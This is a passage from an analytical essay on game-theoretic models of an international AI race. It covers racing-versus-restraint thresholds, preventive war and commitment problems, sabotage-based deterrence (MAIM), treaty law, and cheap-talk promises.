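| Risk of catastrophe when racing | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 21.3 |

The thresholds in the left-hand column fall as the race becomes more dangerous, as one would expect, because a less terrible catastrophe is then enough to put states off. The right-hand column looks wrong, because a more dangerous race makes a state less willing to restrain alone. This happens because s sets both the risk and how much speed a state gains by accepting it. At 30%, a rival that races is so much faster that restraining alone means almost certain defeat. If the gain in speed stays at 0.15 and only the risk falls to 5%, the cooperation threshold rises to about 6.8. So if racers gain a lot of speed for a little extra danger,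 we should expect a prisoner's dilemma over a much wider range than the preprint suggests.

#### A moratorium that somebody wins

I find the treatment of mutual restraint the strangest part of the model, and it does a lot of the work.

When both states show restraint, one of them still builds a superintelligence, safely, and gets the whole prize. With equal states and W at 1, the 0.50 in the table is an even chance of world supremacy or subordination. Restraint here therefore means a delay. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for one in its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with a prohibition only until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe. The result does not cover a treaty under which neither state builds a superintelligence.

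Suppose instead that restraint means not building a superintelligence at all, so that a state racing alone is certain to win. If a world without superintelligence is worth m, a state will match its rival's restraint once C is at least (0.85 − m) / 0.15. For m = 0.5 this threshold is about 2.33, somewhat higher than before. For m = 0.85 or more the threshold is zero or less, and a state would match its rival's restraint even if it thought catastrophe no worse than defeat. Katzke and Futerman take roughly this position. In their argument, states mainly want to survive, so they have little to gain from winning against a rival that has stopped.

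This change removes the unilateral threshold. If the rival races, the risk of catastrophe is 15% whether or not the state races too, but the state has an even chance of winning if it races and no chance if it doesn't. Racing is therefore the best reply to a racing rival, however large C is. In Roussel's version, a state could rationally stop alone only because it might still win while restraining.

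#### Whose fear counts

C is the same for both states in the model, but governments act on what they believe. Suppose one of two equal rivals puts C at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The first faces a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma, so the second races whatever the first does, and the first then does better by racing too. Mutual restraint therefore depends on how dangerous the less alarmed government thinks the race is.

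Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, American polls in which a majority wants superintelligence delayed or sees AI as a risk to humanity, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. This is decent evidence that concern has spread, but weaker evidence about the people who would decide. Some of it is also out of date, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

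People may also race for reasons that a threshold in C doesn't capture. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but exposed the participant who chose it to a growing risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, rather than to attitudes to risk alone. The participants weren't governments, and the risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas losing control of a superintelligence would harm everyone. The result still gives some reason to doubt that frightening leaders about the catastrophe will be enough to restrain them if they remain equally frightened of losing.

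### A simpler model with the same lesson

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) get similar results from a simpler model in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. One of them is certain to build AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one is first with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

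A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the payoff from coming first and B the payoff from coming second, but accelerating also lowers its payoff by c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a coordination game with the payoffs of a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 2.4. If c is 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is 3, each would hold back if it expected the other to.

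For countries to cooperate, the shared cost has to exceed only the part of the advantage of coming first that a country gains by accelerating. The whole advantage, A − B, is 8 in the example, and since x is positive, the part gained by accelerating is always less than half of that. Abraham and colleagues summarise the condition as a comparison of the benefits of being first with the risks, which makes it sound more demanding than it is.

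To hold back, a country must be sufficiently sure that its rival will too. The probability it needs is the gain divided by the cost, c, which comes to 80% when c is 3 and 10% when c is 24. This probability never falls to zero, because once the rival has accelerated, both countries incur c in any case, and a country that holds back only gives up its chance of winning. The same result holds in the altered version of Roussel's model, where one racer is also enough to endanger everybody, so no amount of danger makes it worth stopping alone.

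That assumption may be wrong. If two racers are more dangerous than one, a country that holds back reduces the risk even when its rival doesn't. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that could alter the game. They also note two possibilities that would make racing less attractive. Small accidents might provoke a public backlash that slows the accelerating country, and a country may do well by letting its rival go first and copying it.

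In a repeated version of the model, the race runs over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Until then, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. In the simplest version, where each country fixes its pace at the start, these returns can sustain restraint even when the final prize favours racing, as long as a steady pace brings higher returns in the meantime. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the interim advantage of the steady pace needs to be only about a ninth of the net gain from racing for the prize. If the chance is 50%, it must be as large as that gain. However, interim returns could just as easily favour the faster country, which would have better products to sell and better weapons. Restraint would then be harder to sustain.

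### When each side can see the other move

A single simultaneous choice poorly describes a race that lasts for years. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two competitors who can each see what the other is doing and change speed at any moment. The competitors are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

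In this model, safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of a company's top speed in advancing its capabilities. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. Its likelihood grows or stays the same as the gap widens. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does, so it is a milder restraint than stopping.

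Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety line as unattractive as it actually is. The outcome depends on how this rate compares with two cutoffs.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
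- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, since a company gives up less by waiting for it. Greater danger and greater patience also help. But between the two cutoffs, the companies can still get stuck racing, no matter how close safety research comes to top speed.

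These three ranges resemble Roussel's worlds, except that companies that start level with each other and with safety research are never in a true prisoner's dilemma. Below the lower cutoff, both earn more when both race than when both pace, which is deadlock. Wherever they would both prefer pacing, pacing is an equilibrium. A company that speeds up can't keep the advantage of racing alone, because its rival sees it and can respond at once.

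The dilemma can come back when progress is hidden. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay. During the delay, a company that cheats can build a lead that its rival can't quickly close. When the danger stays in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

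Their formula gives the longest delay that pacing can survive. With the same α and β, safety research at half of top speed, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.75 beyond the safety line, that delay is about 0.27, where 1 is the time a company needs at top speed to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is 0.95, it is about 0.87. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

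This seems to me the most useful result for anyone designing a treaty, because it

ties the prisoner's dilemma to something that governments can change. Whether racing alone pays depends partly on how long a state can race before the other notices.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies for which stopping is permanent. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each company learns immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When the companies also suspect each other of being the type that never stops, too little trust makes disaster certain in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to the end.

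Better monitoring doesn't always help in that middle range. When a company can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, so both may wait. Faster detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and that equilibrium returns only once detection is very fast.

The heads of two leading AI companies have described similar preferences. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind if he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Taken at face value, their answers describe a stag hunt, though executives have the same reasons as governments to sound more willing to stop than they are.

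### Knowing how far the rival has got

In *Racing to the Precipice*, one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that two states should not simply tell each other everything, even if seeing a rival's moves helps. In their model, each team has a level of capability, set by chance, and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safety it has kept, the more likely a disaster is. Enmity, from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds losing to a successful rival. At 1, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

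The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know when they choose how much safety to give up. The figures below apply the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams. The range of capability is how much the teams' abilities can differ, on a scale where a team gains 1 by giving up all safety.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
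| Range of capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Range of capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when neither team knows where it or its rival stands. When both teams know everything, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. In a close race, it must cut them until the other team no longer finds it worthwhile to undercut it. When enmity is low and skill matters little, full knowledge is still safer than each team knowing only about itself.

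Adding more teams also usually makes the race more dangerous, so assuming only two racers affects the result. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that much of the danger attributed to information depends on assuming that the better team always wins. In their model, the better-performing state is only more likely to win, and decisiveness (the inverse of Roussel's σ) measures how strongly performance affects the outcome. When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. Unless the race is highly decisive, the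 first effect is stronger, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the Americans put development before safety in the Manhattan Project partly because they were unsure how much progress the Germans had made. Einstein, who had encouraged Roosevelt to start, later said that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

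These results conflict less than they seem to with the case for transparency in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Armstrong's teams and Emery-Xu's states learn how capable the rival is, then make a single choice about safety that they can't revise. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn what the rival is doing and can respond. If inspectors report that China has stopped training larger systems, the United States has a reason to stop as well, but a report that China is two months behind may give the United States a reason to hurry if the race is still on and a small lead is likely to decide it.

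Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. Roussel's model stops when one state succeeds, but a state that has just lost might well keep building its own superintelligence, less carefully than before.

None of these models, including Roussel's, lets a state attack its rival. Even a small chance of war would move the thresholds. In the example of equal rivals, at C = 1, racing alone is worth 0.57 and mutual restraint 0.50. If a state racing alone ran about a 5% risk of an attack as bad for it as an uncontrolled superintelligence, mutual restraint would be the better outcome for it, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

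## How a race for advanced AI can bring on war

The third premise of the argument for a treaty is that mutual racing risks a catastrophe that both states rank below mutual restraint. War is one of the catastrophes people have in mind, but it isn't obvious why a race would lead to war, because war destroys things that both sides want. If the United States had a 60% chance of winning a war over some disputed benefit, both countries would be better off splitting the benefit 60–40 than fighting for it.

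Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments that understand this sometimes fight anyway. One reason he gave is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff about them. But even states that agree completely about who would win may fail to settle, because one of them can't make a promise that it will still have an interest in keeping when the time comes. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is the part of Fearon's answer that matters most for AI.

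### The promise that a winner can't make

Suppose China believes that the United States will have a decisive advantage next year. The American government sincerely offers to keep treating China as it does now. But once the United States is much stronger, it will be able to get better terms on Taiwan, trade or anything else by demanding them, and nobody will be able to hold it to its earlier offer. A Chinese government that expects this might prefer to fight now, while it still has a fair chance. That would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

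Fearon stresses that the declining state need not expect its rival to attack. It fears the peace that it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. The two governments may also understand each other's motives perfectly, so better communication wouldn't help. One of his examples is 1914, when German leaders risked a general war partly because Russian power was growing. Russia could have promised not to push too hard against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it wasn't worth proposing. (Fearon doesn't claim that this motive alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.)

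Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several kinds of war share the same mechanism. Power shifts so far and so fast that the rising state cannot offer the declining state enough to keep it from fighting.

In a simple version of the calculation, two states share a benefit worth 1 every year, which stands for everything they might fight over. Each values next year's benefit at δ times this year's, where the discount factor δ is less than 1. The riser would win a war with probability p1 this year and p2 in any later year, and the winner keeps the whole benefit for good. War also causes a one-off loss of cA for the decliner and cB for the riser.

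- If the decliner fights now, it can expect (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cA.
- If it waits, it can expect at most 1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) + cB].

The 1 in the second line is this year's whole benefit, which is the most that the riser can hand over before the shift. After that, the riser won't settle for less than a war would bring it, p2/(1 − δ) − cB, and the decliner gets what is left. The decliner therefore fights if

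δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)(cA + δcB).

With δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.5 and p2 = 0.95, the left side is 0.355, so the decliner fights if cA + 0.9cB is below 3.55. All the years from now on are worth a total of 10 on this scale, so fighting could be the decliner's best choice even if the war destroyed about a third of everything at stake. The limit depends on how much the riser's chances improve in one year.

| Riser's chance of winning next year, if it is 50% now | The decliner fights if cA + 0.9cB is below |
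|---|---|
| 55% | (never fights) |
| 70% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 2.2 |
| 95% | 3.55 |

At five percentage points a year, the rising state would still get from 50% to 95% in nine years, but no single year's shift would be large enough to make the declining state fight, even if war destroyed nothing. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether AI increases a state's power suddenly or gradually.

If the condition holds, no promise that the riser would keep can prevent the war. Otherwise, a peaceful deal exists, but the riser might be too greedy to offer it. In Fearon's own model, the riser makes all the demands, so with the same numbers the decliner would fight whenever its losses from fighting were less than 4, however large the riser's losses were.

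Two states that advance side by side don't change each other's chances much, so neither has a strong reason to attack preventively until one is about to pull ahead. A state that races alone is therefore the most likely to provoke an attack. The danger of war lowers the payoff for racing alone, which is the payoff that makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

### When the war itself could be existential

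Suppose a war would destroy both states, and each would lose 20, twice the value of everything at stake. Then cA + 0.9cB would be 38 and, under the formula, no shift in power could make attacking worthwhile.

This is less reassuring if the riser's advantage is decisive. In the formula, cB is the riser's losses from a later war. The prospect of heavy losses protects the decliner, because it forces the riser to offer decent terms. But a state with a decisive advantage might be able to fight with almost no losses. If cB is zero, only the decliner's own losses from war deter it from attacking now.

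That cost may look small if the decliner expects a limited strike, for instance on data centres. Suppose the strike costs it nothing unless it escalates into the war that costs 20. With cB at zero, the decliner attacks if it thinks the chance of escalation is below about 18%. A leader who is too confident of keeping a war small could therefore start one that ends both countries. (The formula flatters limited strikes, because it assumes that whoever wins does so for good, and a country can rebuild its data centres.)

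Deterrence also fails if the declining state thinks subjugation is as bad as extinction. Suppose war now has a 60% chance of destroying both states, and the declining state wins half of the remaining cases. It then has a 20% chance of surviving as an independent state. If waiting leaves it only a 5% chance, a government that cares only about surviving independently will fight, even though war will probably destroy both states. Katzke and Futerman's example rests on a similar assumption.

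### Preventive war and pre-emption

Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" to describe an attack on a rival's AI programme that would usually be called preventive. Draper does this, as does Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A state pre-empts when it expects an attack very soon and wants to strike first.

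Fearon explains pre-emption with the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. States are in the same position if striking first helps them enough. Suppose each has a 70% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 30% chance if it strikes second. If their combined losses from a war would be less than 40% of the value of what is at stake, no way of dividing it will remove the temptation to strike first.

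Fearon doubts that this happens often. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

Mutual fear can also produce a stag hunt, in which neither state wants to attack but each would if it expected the other to. Fearon thinks two governments could easily resolve this by talking, but they might not get the chance if machines act first. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other so quickly that they do great harm before any leader understands what is happening.

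These kinds of war need different remedies. A hotline, or a rule that a human must approve major operations, could help against pre-emption and flash wars. Neither would do much to stop a preventive war, because the attacker fears its rival's future strength rather than an imminent attack.

### How likely an attack is

Experts disagree about whether AI could shift the balance of power far enough to justify a preventive attack. Fearon himself doubts it, arguing in his own chapter of the Perry World House volume that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A rival without AGI could still deliver its weapons by missile, by smuggling them into cities or by other means. It would therefore remain dangerous to invade and could resist coercion over its vital interests. In Fearon's 1995 model, a declining state that could commit itself to fighting later rather than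 giving in would not lose ground, so it would have no need to attack. Nuclear weapons come close to making that commitment possible, at least when the state's survival is at stake.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) approach the question through politics rather than technology. They think preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The formula suggests a reason. A state with a monopoly expects to decline as its rival catches up. If its chance of winning is about to drop from 95% to 50%, it fights when cA + 0.9cB is below 4, and its overwhelming strength keeps its own costs low. Burdette and three other RAND researchers also examined six ways AI might contribute to war, including preventive war, and concluded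 that AI probably won't.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's earlier work to argue the opposite. It applies his two explanations for war to superintelligence and finds a significant risk, mostly because of the commitment problem. Brundage adds that the Cold War became fairly stable only after the two sides had spent a long time on strategy, diplomacy and military contacts. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and a government with so little time may act on worst-case guesses.

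Much of this disagreement is about how large p2 would really be, but a government acts on its own estimate. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, a frightened government could still attack. But if Burdette and Demelash are right, war may add little to the third premise. In the earlier example of equal rivals, the prisoner's dilemma became a stag hunt only once a state racing alone faced about a 5% risk of being attacked.

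### Sabotage as an equilibrium

A state can also hold back a rival through sabotage, without an all-out attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. In the simplest version, each chooses once. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

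Sabotage is the dominant strategy here, as racing was before. The result is a conflict short of full war, in which both countries keep building AI and damaging each other's work.

Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the competition worse.

- A breakthrough in AGI might bring "wonder weapons" that upset the balance of power.
- The two countries might play the game repeatedly.
- Either country might strike the other pre-emptively.

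The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually makes cooperation easier: a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. Fearon's example of gunslingers suggests why this might not work for AGI. Even if two gunslingers expect to meet many times, the threat of retaliation won't deter one from shooting first if the shot would kill the other.

The last extension adds risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of dangerous systems. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on keeping the technology from spreading. This fits the models of the race, in which a large enough shared danger makes restraint worthwhile. But the same danger could encourage sabotage, because a government that expects its rival to lose control of a system has one more reason to wreck that system.

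### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use the threat of sabotage to create stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project by spoiling training runs or physically damaging data centres. Since each state can expect this, none should make the attempt. According to the paper, the great powers are already in this situation.

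The proposal changes an assumption in Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war, where the rising state gets stronger whatever it does, as a country with a growing population might. But a government can decide not to build a superintelligence. If its rival would rather attack than accept its rise, a preventive attack is rational for the rival, and the threat of one is therefore believable. A government that knows this has a reason to stop before the attack comes.

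IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims that critics have often confused. The first is a prediction that the United States won't develop superintelligence alone, because China would act to avoid losing its power and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The second is a recommendation that the two countries increase their AI capabilities slowly and together, under the continued threat of sabotage. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation because they think living under that threat would be terrible.

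Soon after the plan was published, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Their main objection, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. On this view, a government that saw its rival approaching superintelligence would have to choose between giving in and starting a nuclear war, and the rival might bet that it would give in.

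A defender of sabotage as a deterrent can reply that it need not involve bombing. Covert operations against training runs would be far cheaper and might not give the victim enough proof, or enough reason, to go to war. This is a fair answer to the objection about cost, but the sabotage might not work. Spoiling a training run delays a project, and a state that believed it was close to a decisive advantage could isolate its computers and try again. Secrecy also makes sabotage a doubtful deterrent, since a threat can deter only governments that know about it.

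Sabotage can deter only if it is easy enough for the declining state to attempt and effective enough for the rising state to fear. Both sides also need to agree on what counts as an aggressive bid for dominance. Beijing might see an American company's next commercial model as such a bid, and a mistaken attack could start the war that the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent.

Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. In the formula, resilience reduces p2. If a country's defences kept its rival's chance of winning at 55% instead of 95%, that country would have no reason to attack first.

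### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals without giving up the technology. Their "restraint" concerns how a country uses AI rather than whether it holds back in the race. The United States might still build powerful AI, but would show that it won't engage in "trampling", their term for using AI to threaten other countries' survival.

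One method Patell and Guest consider is for the US government to pledge publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the pledge would damage its reputation. They don't expect this to be enough alone. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. And the gains from a decisive advantage could be so large that an aggressive government would make the pledge, wait until it was strong enough, then break it and accept the damage to its reputation.

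They also point out that intentions change. China might believe the current American government is harmless but still worry that the next one won't be, or that overwhelming power would change the current one.

A more promising method is to make trampling difficult or impossible, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. They sketch several measures that might help make restraint believable, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the rules for how AI systems behave and using hardware that prevents certain capabilities. Some of the more powerful measures depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Patell and Guest admit that restraint would be hard to make credible if everyone were certain that the United States alone was about to gain a decisive advantage.

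They are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain, and the formula supports this. Suppose China's government thinks there is only a 25% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage next year, and that the balance will otherwise stay even. Then p2 averages about 61%, and China fights only if cA + 0.9cB is below about 0.5, compared with 3.55 when it was certain. If it puts the chance below about 12%, it doesn't fight at all. Even modest reassurance might therefore matter a lot, though the uncertainty would shrink as the United States got closer to success.

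However, the paper's definition of restraint is too narrow. The declining state in Fearon's model fears the bad terms it will have to accept in peacetime. A promise not to threaten China's survival, even if everybody believed it, would leave the United States free to dictate terms on nearly everything else. Such a promise might satisfy a government that cares only about survival, but not one that would fight over Taiwan.

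### Why a promise not to attack needs a promise not to build

States would have to keep a promise not to attack after the balance of power has shifted, when the other side can no longer do much about a breach, whereas a promise not to build advanced AI applies earlier, while the other side can still respond by restarting its own programme. If both states keep the promise not to build, p2 stays equal to p1, the left side of the formula is negative and neither has a preventive reason to fight. Without that promise, a promise not to attack is hard to believe, whether it comes from one government or is part of a peace treaty among all states. But a state might secretly break a promise not to build, so governments would have to rely on inspection to catch a breakout in time.

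The limits on building needn't be exactly equal. Powell discusses bargains over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. States can make concessions over these without fighting as long as each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. In one version of his model, if a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, a concession leads to war only if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. An agreement that allowed one state a little more computing power might therefore be harmless, unless the extra computing power was enough for that state to reach superintelligence.

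The Budapest Memorandum of 1994 shows what can happen to a promise not to attack when only one side gives up its weapons. Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996, and outsiders could check that Ukraine had kept its promise. Russia kept its promise about its future behavior only until its government preferred to break it, seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022.

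The comparison with AI is weak. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine gave up less usable power than the number of warheads suggests, and keeping the warheads might not have prevented an invasion. Russia was already far stronger than Ukraine in 1994, and its decision to break its promise 20 years later had little to do with a sudden leap in technology. The memorandum gave Ukraine assurances but didn't oblige the United States or Britain to fight for it. Above all, Ukraine disarmed while Russia kept its arsenal. Under a treaty that stopped both the United States and China from building superintelligence, neither would have to depend on the goodwill of a rival that had it.

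## What signing a treaty changes

If the United States and China both kept a promise not to build superintelligence, neither would have much reason to attack the other over AI. The fifth premise of the argument for a treaty is that a signed treaty can make them keep that promise. But "signing" covers several legal steps that can be years apart, and a government can stop partway or back out at the end.

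### From signature to withdrawal

Most of the rules on treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in force since 1980. Wikipedia's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lists 118 ratifications by February 2026. China has joined. The United States has not, but American officials treat much of the convention as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined.

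- **Signature.** A signature commits a state fully only if the parties meant it to (Article 12). Otherwise the signatory must merely avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it ratifies or makes clear that it won't (Article 18).
- **Ratification.** The state formally accepts the obligations (Article 14).
- **Entry into force.** The obligations begin on the terms that the parties have set (Article 24), often once a certain number of states have ratified.
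- **Compliance.** The parties must carry out the treaty in good faith (Article 26), and domestic law is no excuse for failing to (Article 27). If one side of a two-party treaty commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end it (Article 60).
- **Withdrawal.** A party may leave on the treaty's own terms or with everyone's consent (Article 54). If there is no exit clause, it generally can't leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then it must give a year's notice (Article 56).

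The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and by the end of 2025 neither country had ratified it. The treaty had still not come into force, because that requires ratification by 44 named states. President Clinton signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, but in 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join. Even when a treaty is in force, a party can refuse to carry out part of it, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

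The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, has a fairly typical exit clause. Under Article X, a party may withdraw if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and identify the events.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and announced in March 1993 that it was leaving, after inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. It suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before the required three months' notice ended. In January 2003 it again announced that it was leaving, and claimed that it owed only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. The other parties have never settled whether it left lawfully, and the dispute did not stop it from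 testing its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

A clause like this would let the United States or China lawfully leave an AI treaty, but leaving openly would be less tempting than it looks, because the rival would have three months to prepare and could start racing on the same day. Both states' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma would then fall from 3 to 2, and neither would get the 4 for racing alone. The danger is that a state might prepare secretly while still a member and give notice only when nearly finished, as North Korea seems to have done. A longer notice period wouldn't help much against that.

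### A promise that costs nothing

Game theorists call a promise that can be made or broken without penalty cheap talk. It leaves racing dominant in a strict prisoner's dilemma but looks more useful in a stag hunt. With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier (4 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing, 1 for restraining alone), talks that raised the American estimate of the chance that China will show restraint from 40% to 60% would be enough to stop the United States racing.

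The game theorist Robert Aumann objected to this in his 1990 paper *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*. Suppose China promises to restrain. It wants the United States to restrain whether it means to keep the promise, which would get it 4 rather than 1, or to race, which would get it 3 rather than 2. It would therefore make the same promise either way. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

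In a stag hunt, a state that prefers mutual restraint might still plan to race because it doubts its rival. In Aumann's example, put in terms of an AI race, the payoffs are 9 for mutual restraint, 8 for racing alone, 7 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. A player must be 87.5% sure that the other will show restraint before restraint is worthwhile. A player less sure than that would race and hope that the other believed its promise of restraint.

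The objection holds only if a racing state wants its rival to hold back. This is usually true in an AI race, because a state is more likely to win if its rival isn't trying. But a state that feared that leading alone would provoke an attack might prefer its rival to keep pace, and it would then have no reason to promise restraint falsely.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accepted the logic of Aumann's argument but suspected that talking would bring the players to the better outcome anyway. The case for their view is that a player who expects the other to believe a promise does best to keep it. If China thinks its promise has persuaded the United States, it gets 4 by restraining and only 3 by racing. Aumann imagines a player who has already chosen a move and now wants to influence the other side, while Farrell and Rabin's reply works best for a player who makes the promise before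 choosing.

Charness tested this difference in the laboratory, with one player in each pair sending a message to the other. Without messages, participants chose the risky cooperative move only 35% of the time. This rose to 94% when the sender wrote a message announcing cooperation before choosing a move. When participants knew that the sender had chosen a move before writing, the message made no statistically detectable difference. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, also found that communication moved players towards the better equilibrium. Their results support Aumann more than Charness's do, however, because agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular move, as in Aumann's example.

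Washington and Beijing have already started racing, so each might reasonably suspect that the other had already decided to continue its programmes, whatever it promised. A promise might be easier to believe if a government made it before a decision that outsiders could see was still open, such as whether to build a new generation of data centres.

The laboratory participants knew each other's payoffs, at least in money, but neither government can be sure of the other's. Farrell and Rabin's reply wouldn't apply to a government in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would gain by lying even if it were believed.

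### Making the promise costly

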